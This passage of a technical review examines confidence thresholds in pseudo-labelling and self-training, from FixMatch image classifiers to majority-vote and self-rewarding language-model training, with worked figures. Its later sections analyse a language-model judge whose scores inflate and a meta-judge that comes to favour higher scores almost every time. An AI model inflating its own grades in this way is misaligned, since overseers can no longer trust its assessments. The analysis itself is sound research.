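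The inequality is useful when a paper gives accuracy and acceptance but not the error rate among accepted labels. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labelled images, FixMatch's accuracy is only about 51%. If we assume its acceptance rate there rose to 80%, we can infer that at least 36% of the accepted labels would be wrong. This example shows that the low error rates in the CIFAR-10 table depend on an easy dataset as well as on the threshold. When acceptance is lower than accuracy, the bound is negative and gives no information.

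Numerical measurements taken throughout training are harder to find. Chen and colleagues define the "quantity" of pseudo-labels as the average weight they receive in training and their "quality" as the share of that weight on correct labels. For a fixed threshold, where every accepted label has the same weight, these correspond to the acceptance rate and to one minus the accepted error rate. They plot both for CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images, comparing FixMatch, FlexMatch and their own method, SoftMatch, which gives less confident labels a lower weight instead of rejecting them. They describe the curves in words, saying that SoftMatch used more of the unlabelled data and had more accurate labels throughout, while label quality fluctuated more under FixMatch and FlexMatch.

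They do give two figures for a toy problem, in which a small network must separate two crescent-shaped groups of points with only four labelled examples. FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of the labels used under FlexMatch were wrong. These figures illustrate the two kinds of failure, but they are weak evidence of how common either one is with real images.

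Methods with similar acceptance rates can also differ in accuracy. *Probability-Density-Aware Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods that spread labels between similar images, both with τ = 0.95. The older method relies on how close two images are in the network's internal representation. The newer one also considers how dense the data is between them, since a sparse region often separates two classes. The methods produced almost the same number of high-confidence labels, but more of the newer method's labels were correct. This result also comes from plotted curves, without printed values.

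### Easy classes pass and hard classes starve

An overall acceptance rate can hide large differences between classes. The model's confidence may reach 0.95 early for photographs of ships but stay below it for cats, which look more like dogs. Wang and colleagues criticise a single fixed threshold for ignoring such differences, and their two-class formula also gives lower acceptance when the classes are more alike.

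The gradient makes the gap wider. Each class's logit includes a bias, a constant that is the same for all images. When the classifier trains on accepted labels, every image accepted as a cat pushes the cat bias up by 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to cat, and every image accepted under another label pushes it down by p. If no images are accepted as cats, the unlabelled data only pushes the bias down. This lowers the cat score a little on every image, which makes the next cat less likely to pass. Labelled images of cats push the bias up, but there may be only four of them.

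Sohn and colleagues tested a correction called distribution alignment. It multiplies each class's probability by the class's frequency among the labelled images, divided by its frequency in the classifier's recent predictions, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the classifier predicts cats at half their labelled frequency and ships at twice theirs. An image that scores 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for ship and 0.05 for a third class that needs no correction then gets 0.96 for cat and passes the threshold.

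On CIFAR-100 with 400 labelled images, alignment reduced FixMatch's error rate from 49.95% to 40.14%. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled images, the error rate fell from 11.38% to 9.47%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, FixMatch did not train well without alignment when only 1% of the images had labels. Imbalance between classes therefore seems to matter a great deal when labels are scarce. But alignment can also change which class has the highest score, so the improvement does not come only from accepting more images of neglected classes.

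Chen and colleagues point out that favouring rarely predicted classes probably creates more wrong labels when hard labels are used. They therefore use the corrected probabilities only to set each image's weight, and take the label from the original prediction.

### A speech recognition example

*Filter and Evolve* (Jin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) used a score threshold to train a speech recogniser. The researchers started with wav2vec 2.0, a network already trained on unlabelled audio, and trained it further on 10 hours of transcribed speech. The recogniser then transcribed another 90 hours. Transcripts that scored above the threshold joined the training data, and the retrained recogniser transcribed the 90 hours again in the next round.

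A recording's score is the recogniser's confidence in its top choice for each short time frame, averaged over the recording. The thresholds are negative, which suggests the scores are log probabilities. If so, a threshold of −0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.95 per frame.

Jin and colleagues held the threshold constant for three rounds, then lowered it by 0.01 and repeated the process. The results below are the best from each set of three rounds. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

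| Score threshold | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 7.87% | 14.06% |
| −0.04 | 7.63% | 13.81% |
| −0.05 | 7.47% | 12.93% |
| −0.06 | 7.60% | 13.73% |

Jin and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off in which more data helps at first and lower-quality data hurts at −0.06. This is hard to confirm because the threshold fell over the rounds, so the recogniser at −0.05 had also had more training than the one at −0.03. The recogniser changed every round, so the acceptance rate could have changed even while the threshold stayed the same, but the results don't include a rate for each round.

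The filter made a fairly small difference. Training only on the 10 transcribed hours gave a word error rate of 11.10% on clear speech. Adding all the machine transcripts without a filter lowered it to 7.92%, and filtering them with the best threshold lowered it to 7.47%. A filter that used the true transcripts to keep only recordings whose machine transcripts had less than 10% of words wrong reached 7.55%. On this task, most of the machine transcripts were apparently good enough to be useful.

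An average over frames can also hide a local error. Suppose a recogniser is certain about every frame of a 500-frame recording except the 20 frames of one word, where its confidence is 0.5. The average log-probability is 20 × ln(0.5) / 500 = −0.028, so the recording passes even the strictest of the four thresholds, although the recogniser is nearly guessing at that word.

### What the measurements say about calibration

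Jin and colleagues blame poor calibration for many of the wrong labels in pseudo-labelling, since a badly calibrated model can be confident and wrong. They say that starting from a pre-trained network reduces the problem, but their evidence is word error rates, which do not measure calibration. Guo and colleagues had already found that networks trained on ordinary labelled data are commonly overconfident, so pseudo-labelling may not cause all of the overconfidence.

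The CIFAR-10 table allows a rough test of calibration. If the scores are calibrated, no more than 1 − τ of the accepted labels should be wrong. The measured error rate is below this limit at τ = 0.95 (3.47% against 5%) and at τ = 0.97 (2.30% against 3%). But at τ = 0.99 it is 2.06%, more than twice the 1% limit, so the classifier in that run was overconfident about the images it accepted.

The first two results don't show that those classifiers were well calibrated. If most accepted images scored above 0.99, as one would expect after a million steps of pushing confidence towards 1, an error rate of 3.47% would also be too high for those scores. The table gives no average score, so we can't tell whether they were that high. It doesn't show calibration drift either. Measuring drift would require the same check at several points in training, preferably on images grouped by score. Sohn and colleagues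 suggested combining FixMatch with better calibration methods as future work.

Zhu and colleagues found that confidence scores on unlabelled images became increasingly concentrated near 1 as training went on. They also found that correct pseudo-labels scored higher than incorrect ones from very early in training, when almost no scores reached 0.95. The classifier can therefore already distinguish good labels from bad ones at that stage, but a fixed threshold of 0.95 is too high to accept most of the good ones.

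Zhu and colleagues also found that the classifier's confidence was distributed differently on its labelled training images than on unlabelled ones, so they decided against training a filter on the labelled images. A calibration check on those images could be misleading about the unlabelled pool for the same reason. The check needs labelled images that the classifier has not trained on.

Some medical imaging methods select labels by entropy instead of confidence. Wu and colleagues warn that this can still lead to confirmation bias, because the entropy comes from the same model's output. With two classes, such as organ and background, the two filters are equivalent, so switching to entropy gives no protection against overconfidence. For example, a confidence of at least 0.95 is the same condition as an entropy of at most 0.199 (using natural logarithms).

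### What holds confidence back

Training on accepted labels raises their scores. If nothing counteracted this, we might expect every run to end with confident but wrong predictions. Other parts of FixMatch's training usually prevent that outcome.

Only the labelled images bring in outside information. If the classifier gives a labelled cat a 0.9 probability of being a dog, the true label pushes the dog logit down by 0.9. In a standard run with 250 labelled images, the classifier sees each one about 268,000 times, with small random changes. Once it gets them all right with high confidence, they provide almost no further correction, even if it is still wrong about many unlabelled images.

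When Sohn and colleagues trained on weakly altered copies instead of strongly altered ones, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This is probably because a strongly altered copy forces the classifier to recognise the same object under difficult conditions, while a second weakly altered copy mostly trains it to repeat its first answer with more confidence. When they strongly altered the scoring copy as well, training diverged early, and when they left that copy unaltered, the classifier overfitted its own guessed labels. They reported only accuracy for the collapsed run, so it is not known whether the acceptance rate kept rising as the labels got worse.

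Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step, also limits confidence. A probability of exactly 1 would require infinitely large differences between logits, and smaller weights keep those differences small. Sohn and colleagues found that, with few labels, setting weight decay ten times too high or too low could lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. They did not measure how much of that drop came from weight decay's effect on confidence.

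Other methods take the pseudo-labels from a slower copy of the model. In the "mean teacher" design that Wu and colleagues build on, a student network trains in the usual way, and a teacher network provides the labels. After each step, the teacher's weights become a running average of the student's:

teacherₜ = α · teacherₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · studentₜ

With α = 0.999, for example, the teacher moves 0.1% of the way towards the student at each step, so a brief jump in the student's confidence has little effect on the labels. A lasting rise does affect them, because the teacher covers half the distance in about 700 steps, and FixMatch trains for about a million. FixMatch also keeps a running average, but uses it only to measure final performance. It always uses the latest network to determine which images pass.

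## Majority-vote thresholds in training without answer keys

A language model can answer the same maths problem many times, and the share of answers that agree can serve as its confidence in place of a class probability, which it does not output. For questions that have no answer key, several training methods use the most common answer as the label and reward the model for giving it. This directly raises the share of answers that agree.

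### Training towards the majority answer

The standard method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a benchmark's questions without the answers and had a model write 64 solutions to each. The most common final answer became the pseudo-label. They trained the model on 32 of the 64 solutions, giving each a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The update made the rewarded solutions more probable, and the updated model wrote the solutions for the next vote when the question came up again.

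Here the candidate is a question with its pseudo-label, and the score is the share of solutions whose answer matches that label. The original TTRL has no threshold, so it accepts every question. A threshold of τ = 0.2 would keep only questions on which at least 20% of the solutions give the same answer.

If 40% of the solutions agree with the pseudo-label, the average reward is 0.4, so the training objective and the filter's score are the same quantity. As in pseudo-labelling for images, training raises the score whether or not the label is correct. If 40% of the solutions answer 12 and 35% answer 15, training makes 12 more common even if 15 is right.

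Even so, TTRL often improves a model greatly. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer, so training towards it can help. The vote can also improve. On another competition set, AMC, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. More agreement alone could not have produced that, because a model that always gave its original majority answers would only have matched the original vote.

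The gains depend on the model's prior knowledge. Zuo and colleagues split the MATH-500 benchmark into five difficulty levels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each separately. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest.

### Right rewards from wrong labels

Before training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". When the pseudo-label is wrong, a solution with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. This happened often because the untrained model's wrong answers were widely scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of all predictions.

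The rewards go wrong in two cases, when a solution matches a wrong label and when a correct solution fails to match it. Let L be the share of questions with a correct label. On the questions with a wrong label, let m be the average share of solutions that match the label and c the average share that are correct. Then

reward accuracy = 1 − (1 − L)(m + c)

With L = 0.37 and a reward accuracy of 0.92, m + c is about 13%. If the model's answers later concentrate on the wrong labels, m grows and reward accuracy falls, even if no label changes.

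Reward accuracy also makes the training signal look better than it is. TTRL's usual training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 10% of the solutions match the label, each of them gets a weight of +3 and each of the others gets −0.33. The matching solutions have half of the total absolute weight, however few they are. When the label is wrong, that half pushes the model towards a wrong answer, even if most of the rewards are right.

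### Fixed thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, directly tested fixed thresholds on agreement. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on the questions of the MATH training set. In the run without a filter, label accuracy stayed around 70% while reward accuracy fell from near 95% to about 80%. The model's answers became more alike, including the wrong ones. Pan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap", which resembles confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling.

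The formula above gives a rough idea of how much more alike the answers became. With 30% of labels wrong, a reward accuracy of 95% means that m + c was about 17%, and 80% means that it was about 67%. Since the pseudo-label has at least as many votes as the correct answer, m is at least half of the sum. The average wrong label therefore had at most 17% of the votes early in training and at least 33% later. These figures are inferred from rounded values, not measured, but they suggest that a threshold of 0.2 would stop working because the average wrong label's vote share rises above it during training.

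Pan and colleagues then added thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, which require at least 7 and 13 of the 64 solutions to agree. Both filters raised label accuracy at first, because questions with little agreement are more likely to have wrong labels. As the answers became more consistent, label accuracy converged to that of the unfiltered run. Reward accuracy was no better than without a filter. The paper shows these results as curves and does not give the filters' acceptance rates. The convergence suggests that nearly all questions were passing by then, though it could also mean that rejected questions no longer had worse labels than the rest.

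The results for the final models' accuracy on four benchmarks were less clear-cut. The table gives the percentage of correct first attempts, averaged over 16 tries. GPQA tests difficult science questions, and the other three benchmarks test math.

| Training run | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, no filter | 65.1 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 30.9 |
| TTRL, τ = 0.1 | 63.3 | 33.1 | 3.8 | 31.1 |
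| TTRL, τ = 0.2 | 66.2 | 34.8 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| CoVerRL | 69.0 | 36.0 | 9.8 | 32.9 |
| CoVerRL, verifier not trained | 64.6 | 34.3 | 5.6 | 29.1 |
| CoVerRL, verifier trained but not used as a filter | 67.1 | 34.6 | 7.1 | 29.6 |
| CoVerRL, standard clipping | 66.8 | 33.1 | 6.5 | 31.2 |

The run with a threshold of 0.2 scored higher than the unfiltered run on all four benchmarks, by 0.8 to 3.7 points, although its labels were no longer more accurate by the end of training. The more accurate labels early in training may have had a lasting effect. The threshold of 0.1 raised scores on two benchmarks and lowered them on the other two. Small differences could be due to chance, especially on AIME, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

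Both thresholds are low. A threshold of 0.6 would have kept out wrong labels for longer, but it would also have rejected many correct labels on hard questions. Because training keeps increasing agreement, we expect that more and more wrong labels would eventually pass a higher threshold too. Pan and colleagues did not test a higher threshold.

### A constant rule with a trained verifier

CoVerRL, Pan and colleagues' own method, replaces the agreement threshold with a verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt. After the vote, the verifier reads up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer and judges each one correct or wrong. The question stays in the training data only if the verifier judges more than half of them correct. This cutoff is fixed, like a threshold of 0.2, but the scorer changes with every training step.

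In this case the filter improved. The share of wrong items that the verifier caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of the correct ones throughout. (The paper calls these the true negative rate and the false positive rate, respectively.) If 30 of 100 questions had wrong labels, the early verifier would accept about 90 questions, 26% of them with wrong labels, and the later one would accept about 82, 18% of them with wrong labels. The acceptance rate and the share of accepted questions with wrong labels both fall, although the rule is the same.

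Pan and colleagues don't report an acceptance rate for each step, but we can infer an average from their sample counts. Each step uses 64 questions with 16 solutions each, or 1,024 solutions if every question passes. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an average of 799 solutions per step reached training, about 78%. The rate was also 78% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and about 90% for Qwen2.5-7B. These averages cover whole runs, so they don't show whether acceptance rose or fell.

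The verifier is trained on labels from the vote. Solutions with the majority answer are labeled "correct", and those with the least common answer are labeled "wrong". When the majority is wrong, the verifier is therefore trained to approve a mistake. Pan and colleagues argue that the contrast is still informative, because majority answers are right more often than rare ones and the verifier has to examine the reasoning to tell them apart. When they removed the verifier's written reasoning, its replies shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 steps, and it judged less accurately.

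Tests with outside labels confirm that Qwen3-1.7B-Base became better at judging answers. Its accuracy as a verifier on MATH500 rose from 55.8% to 81.2%, and its mathematical reasoning score on RewardBench, a separate test of how well models judge answers, rose from 46.8 to 56.4. But Llama's accuracy in judging its answers to the GPQA science questions fell slightly, from 56.9% to 55.2%.

Without training for the verifier, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 69.0% to 64.6%, slightly below plain TTRL. When Pan and colleagues trained the verifier but did not use it as a filter, accuracy was 67.1%. Practice at checking solutions apparently helps the model solve problems, so the weaker filter explains only part of the drop to 64.6%. Comparing the full method with the run that only dropped the filter isolates the filter's effect better, and the difference is 1.9 points on MATH500.

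Part of CoVerRL's advantage also comes from a training setting. Clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of an output, and CoVerRL raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 to keep answers varied. With the standard limit, CoVerRL did slightly better than TTRL with τ = 0.2 on MATH500 and slightly worse on the other three benchmarks. TTRL collapsed when Pan and colleagues tried the higher limit.

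*RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reuses a trained model as the judge, in a system that finds regions in aerial images. In each round, the previous round's model scores the new model's proposals. Test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds. The system has no vote or acceptance threshold, so it shows only that a judge can change between rounds without ruining the training.

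### A verifier that rejects everything

Training can also teach a verifier to reject almost everything, the opposite of score inflation. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by combining majority voting with PAG, an existing method in which a model checks its solution and revises it if it finds a mistake. They did not balance the number of examples labelled "correct" and "wrong". The share of correct answers that the verifier accepted fell to near zero, while the share of wrong answers it rejected rose to nearly 100%. The accuracy of the revised answers fell from around 45% to almost nothing, and first attempts then broke down as well.

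If a filter had used these verdicts, its acceptance rate would have fallen to about zero. A fixed rule can therefore become too strict as well as too lenient. A figure like "nearly 100% of errors caught" means little without the share of correct items the filter discards.

Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training data. Solutions that reach the majority answer resemble one another, while wrong solutions vary widely, so they think the model learned the features of wrong solutions and lost the ability to recognise right ones. CoVerRL uses equal numbers of each, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict earns only half the possible reward. But it also uses a different training algorithm from the run that collapsed, so balance alone may not explain the different result.

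### Harder questions in later rounds

Label accuracy can also fall because the questions get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EasyRL, a method whose results let us separate this effect from a change in the scorer. Training starts with 2,000 easy maths problems that have answers. The model then labels 18,000 harder ones in rounds. It answers each question twice and accepts the answer if both attempts agree. If they disagree, it reviews its proposed answers and chooses one, and the method accepts some of these choices too. Accepted questions leave the pool, so the next round uses only those that remain.

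Yu and colleagues also had each round's model label all 18,000 questions again. The table gives both sets of results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The leftover counts are calculated from the number of questions accepted in each round.

| Round | All 18,000: both attempts agree | All 18,000: label accuracy | Questions left over | Leftovers: both attempts agree | Accuracy on data selected from leftovers |
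|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 31.9% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 20.8% | 37.1% | 10,517 | 12.5% | 24.7% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 38.3% | 6,439 | 7.8% | 13.8% |

The scorer improved, with label accuracy on the same questions rising in every round. Accuracy fell on the newly selected data because earlier rounds had already taken the questions that were easiest for the model. The average difficulty of the selected questions rose from 6.7 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale.

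The Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct results look more like score inflation. On the full set of questions, the agreement rate rose from 9.8% to 31.7%, while label accuracy rose only from 17.7% to 25.3%. For the 1.5B model in the table, both measures rose by about the same number of points.

EasyRL also doesn't clearly use a fixed threshold. Its method section describes a cutoff of 0.3 on the entropy of the answers, but its appendix explains that 0.3 is the share of questions with disagreeing answers to accept, starting with the lowest entropy. The counts match the appendix. In round 1, the two attempts agreed on about 2,975 questions, and adding 30% of the other 15,025 (4,508) gives the reported total of 7,483. The rule accepts 30% of the questions with disagreement, however poor they are. By the same arithmetic, these questions made up 60% of the accepted data in round 1 and 78% in round 3.

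Despite so many wrong labels, the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 37.1% after the first round to 40.3% after the third, then levelled off and was 39.5% after the fifth. Lucky hits may explain part of the gain, and every round also included the 2,000 problems with reliable answers.

### Filters with a lower and an upper limit

Some systems write their own questions, which adds another way for the candidates to change. In R-Zero, a system from 2025, one model (the challenger) writes questions and another (the solver) answers them. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), each model is frozen while the other trains. R-Zero keeps a question only if between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree. *V-Zero* (2026) applies the same limits to questions about images.

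*RISE* (2026) gives the usual reason for setting both upper and lower limits on agreement. Questions on which almost all answers agree are too easy to teach the model much, and those with very little agreement tend to have unreliable labels. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) adds a condition on the second most common answer, because a label can change from one sample to the next if the top two answers have similar shares. A question with shares of 45% and 40% can therefore fail where one with 45% and 10% passes.

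With an upper limit, the acceptance rate can fall as well as rise when agreement increases. Suppose 100 questions have no answer key, and the top answer has 20% of the votes on 30 of them, 50% on 40 and 90% on the other 30. A filter that accepts shares between 30% and 80% accepts 40 questions. If every share rises by 15 points, with a maximum of 100%, it accepts 70. If the shares then rise by another 20 points, it accepts only the 30 questions that started with the least agreement. The labels stay the same throughout. With only the lower limit, the filter would accept 70 questions at first and all 100 after each rise.

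An upper limit offers some protection against the consensus trap because it removes wrong labels on which nearly all answers agree. But it also removes correct labels on easy questions, which can make the remaining data worse overall. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found this in R-Zero, using GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether 200 questions from each of five rounds were well posed. The share of invalid questions grew over the rounds, and filtering by agreement increased it further. The likely reason is that many well-posed questions were easy enough to exceed the upper limit, while flawed ones produced the moderate disagreement that the filter accepts.

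An invalid question may have no right answer, so a better solver would not fix its label. To test whether such questions do harm, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. In one version, 507 questions were invalid. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those questions while keeping their difficulty about the same. The researchers concluded that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline.

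Refreshing the questions at known times helps separate their difficulty from changes in the solver. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system based on R-Zero in which the solver gets new questions every ten steps, and its accuracy reward drops sharply each time. The solver barely changes in a single step, so the new questions must account for nearly all of the drop.

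*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a rare paper that reports a measured acceptance rate for each round. One model writes 1,000 questions per round and answers each one 16 times. The filter divides the entropy of the answers by its maximum of 4 bits and keeps questions that score between 0.3 and 0.7. If two answers get eight votes each, the entropy is 1 bit, or 0.25 on this scale, and the filter would reject the question as already mastered. An even split gives the highest entropy possible with two answers, so every question that the filter keeps has at least three different answers.

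For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of questions between the limits rose from 47.5% in round 1 to 70.9% in round 5. This rise is intended, because training teaches the model to write questions that fall between them. Over the same rounds, the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell by half. AERO instead takes its labels from a stricter check, in which the model assumes its two most common answers are wrong and solves the problem again from each. It accepts a label only if both new solutions agree.

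| Round | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of AERO's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00% | 72.27% |
| 2 | 62.32% | 74.97% |
| 3 | 44.53% | 64.53% |
| 4 | 43.28% | 61.04% |
| 5 | 35.06% | 50.91% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions, which fits the fall in both columns. They also argue that voting increasingly reinforces shared mistakes, since the gap between the columns widened from 2 points to 16. But AERO's check discards questions on which the new solutions disagree, so its labels may come from an easier subset. The reference answers came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, which may have made more mistakes as the questions got harder.

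Whatever the cause, the same limits no longer guaranteed the same label quality. The filter still helped: without it, the 7B model's best overall score across nine benchmarks was 45.8, compared with 48.5 for the full method and 45.7 for the untrained model. Measuring how much of the decline came from the scorer would require the round-5 model to answer the round-1 questions again, as Yu and colleagues' models did with their 18,000 problems.

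## Language models that grade their own responses

Majority voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers. It can't rate essays or advice, because no two responses will be the same. Self-rewarding systems instead have the model grade each response, so training changes how the model grades as well as how it writes.

### A five-point judging prompt

Several of these systems use a prompt that Yuan and colleagues wrote for their 2024 experiments with Llama 2 70B. It contains a request, a response and five criteria, each worth one point:

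1. The response is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete.
2. It covers a substantial part of the request.
3. It answers the basic elements of the request in a useful way.
4. It clearly reads as an AI assistant's answer, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
5. It fits the request perfectly, with expert knowledge and nothing superfluous.

The model justifies its grade in up to 100 words and then states the total. The fourth point depends partly on style. A useful answer that reads like a forum post can earn at most three points, so a threshold of 4 also selects for the tone of an AI assistant.

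The prompt's wording greatly affects the grades. With this prompt, a model that had seen no grading examples agreed with human annotators on which of two responses was better 65.1% of the time. With an earlier prompt by Li and colleagues, which describes each of the five grades separately, the same model agreed 26.6% of the time.

Before the first self-rewarding round, Yuan and colleagues also trained the model to grade responses. They had an earlier version of the model grade responses that humans had ranked, and kept the gradings that put them in the same order as the humans had, which gave 1,630 training examples. This check compares only the order of the scores, so a judge that added half a point to every score could still pass.

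When the researchers skipped this step, the scores typically converged to 4. Most responses to a prompt then tied, and the first round produced only 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964. With such a judge, raising the threshold from 4 to 4.5 would reduce the share of accepted responses from almost all to almost none.

### How training on responses changes the judge

The pairs train the model through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The loss for one pair is

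L = −log σ(β(g₁ − g₂))

g₁ is the change in the log-probability of the higher-scored response since the start of the round, and g₂ is the corresponding change for the lower-scored response. The logistic function σ turns the difference between g₁ and g₂ into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Training lowers the loss by making the higher-scored response more probable relative to the lower-scored one.

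In Yuan and colleagues' method, these pairs contain responses to users but no gradings. Training on them still changes how the model grades, because the same weights produce both the responses and the gradings. The researchers suggest that a model that follows instructions better should also grade better, because grading is itself an instruction-following task.

They tested this on responses that humans had written and ranked, which stayed the same throughout:

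| Judge | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | Responses with a perfect 5 that humans ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| No grading examples | 65.1% | 39.6% |
| With grading examples | 78.7% | 41.5% |
| After one self-rewarding round | 80.4% | 44.3% |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 81.7% | 43.2% |

The judge did improve, but the grading examples added 13.6 points to its pairwise accuracy and the two self-rewarding rounds only 3.0.

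The last column comes closest to testing a fixed threshold, since it covers only responses that scored 5. Each prompt had 2.85 responses on average, so a response picked at random would be the best one about 35% of the time. Responses that scored 5 were the best slightly more often than that, and the rate barely changed between rounds. More than half of the responses accepted at a threshold of 5 would therefore not be the best for their prompt, although a second-best response may still be good. Yuan and colleagues did not report how many responses scored 5, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

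One variant of the method used a threshold of 5, a perfect score, and added the 11,254 responses that met it to the ordinary training data. The extra data didn't help: the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. Training on pairs worked much better, raising the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, from 9.9% to 20.4% in two rounds.

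The threshold may not have caused that failure. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its highest-rated response to each prompt, with no threshold. Its win rate on the same test rose from 6.0% to 7.3% after two rounds, then fell to 5.6% after four. With training on pairs of better and worse responses, the win rate reached 19.7%. A model therefore seems to learn more from self-graded responses when it also sees a worse response for comparison, however the system selects the good ones.

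### Training the judge on its own judgments

In Yuan and colleagues' method, the judge improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the judge directly. The model plays a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same response and picks the more accurate one.

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after training on grading examples like those above. Each round used 5,000 prompts and had these steps:

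1. The model writes seven responses to each prompt.
2. As judge, it grades every response 11 times with the five-point prompt, and the average becomes the response's score.
3. For each prompt, the system picks the response with the most varied grades.
4. As meta-judge, the model compares the judgments of that response two at a time, in both orders.
5. A rating formula similar to the one used in chess ranks the judgments by their wins, and the top and bottom ones form a training pair.
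6. DPO trains the model on these pairs of judgments as well as on pairs of responses.

The first two rounds included both kinds of pairs, and the last two included only pairs of responses. Over the four rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the length of its responses, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A comparison run without the meta-judge reached 35.5%.

### From 4.1 to 4.7 on responses from the same model

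The researchers measured how the judge's scores had shifted by having the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct write seven responses to each prompt in a validation set. The judge then graded each response 11 times. The same model wrote the responses throughout, so the test corresponds to the old-candidates column in the two-by-two table of scorers and candidates. After two rounds of judge training, the mean score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7.

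This is score inflation. The mean had risen about two thirds of the way from its earlier value to the scale's maximum of 5.

With a threshold of 4.5, a filter would reject a response with an average grade of 4.1. If that average rose with the mean to 4.7, the same response, unchanged, would pass two rounds later. This example is hypothetical, because Meta-Rewarding selects responses by their relative scores and has no such threshold.

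The paper shows the full distribution of scores only as a curve, so readers have to infer the acceptance rate at 4.5. On a scale that ends at 5, a mean of 4.7 requires at least 40% of the scores to be 4.5 or higher. A mean of 4.1 doesn't require any to be that high, since every score could be 4.1.

The judge also began to give grades such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt calls for whole points. The researchers note that these grades help distinguish between good responses. But a response that used to get a 5 and now gets a 4.9 would pass a threshold of 4.5 and fail a threshold of 5, even though the average score has gone up.

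### How a preference for high scores trains inflation

The researchers trace the shift to the meta-judge. In the first round, when two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63.04% of the time. After one round of training, this rose to 97.68%.

A meta-judge's preference for higher scores directly affects the judge's training. Suppose the judge grades one response 11 times, with totals from 3 to 5. A meta-judge that nearly always prefers the higher score will rank a judgment ending in 5 first and one ending in 3 last. DPO then makes the 5 more probable and the 3 less probable. The update is the same whether the response deserves a 5 or a 3, because the loss includes only the two judgments and which one ranked higher.

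In the first round, 63 of every 100 such comparisons pushed scores up by favouring the higher score and 37 favoured the lower one, a surplus of 26. In the second round, the surplus was 95. The real imbalance in the training data may have been larger still, because only the best and worst of up to 11 judgments enter a pair.

In a hypothetical example, a judge gives a response a 3 in 20% of its judgments, a 4 in 50% and a 5 in 30%, for a mean of 4.1. If training changes these shares to 2%, 26% and 72%, the mean rises to 4.7.

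If the judge's scores scatter on both sides of the right one, the higher of two scores should be the more accurate only about half of the time, and a meta-judge that chooses the higher score in 98% of cases can hardly be comparing accuracy. Higher scores could be more accurate if the judge had been too strict. The meta-judge also became more likely to choose whichever judgment came first. When both gave the same score, it chose the first one 48% of the time in round 1 and 88% in round 2.

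The paper does not explain why the preference for high scores grew so quickly. The first round may have made the model more likely in general to produce judgments that gave high scores, and therefore more likely to rate such judgments as accurate when it acted as meta-judge, which would have made the inflation self-reinforcing.

### The scores rose while the ranking stayed about as good

The researchers tested the judge's ranking separately from the level of its scores. They had each round's judge pick the best and worst of seven responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 then compared the two, and ties counted as half an agreement. The researchers also compared the judge's rankings with human rankings on 190 prompts.

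| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with GPT-4, run without a meta-judge | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 61.66% | 61.66% | 63.20% |
| After round 1 | 60.06% | 55.17% | 57.73% |
| After round 2 | 61.57% | 54.89% | 66.64% |
| After round 3 | 63.43% | 61.13% | 63.35% |
| After round 4 | 64.50% | 64.44% | 62.96% |

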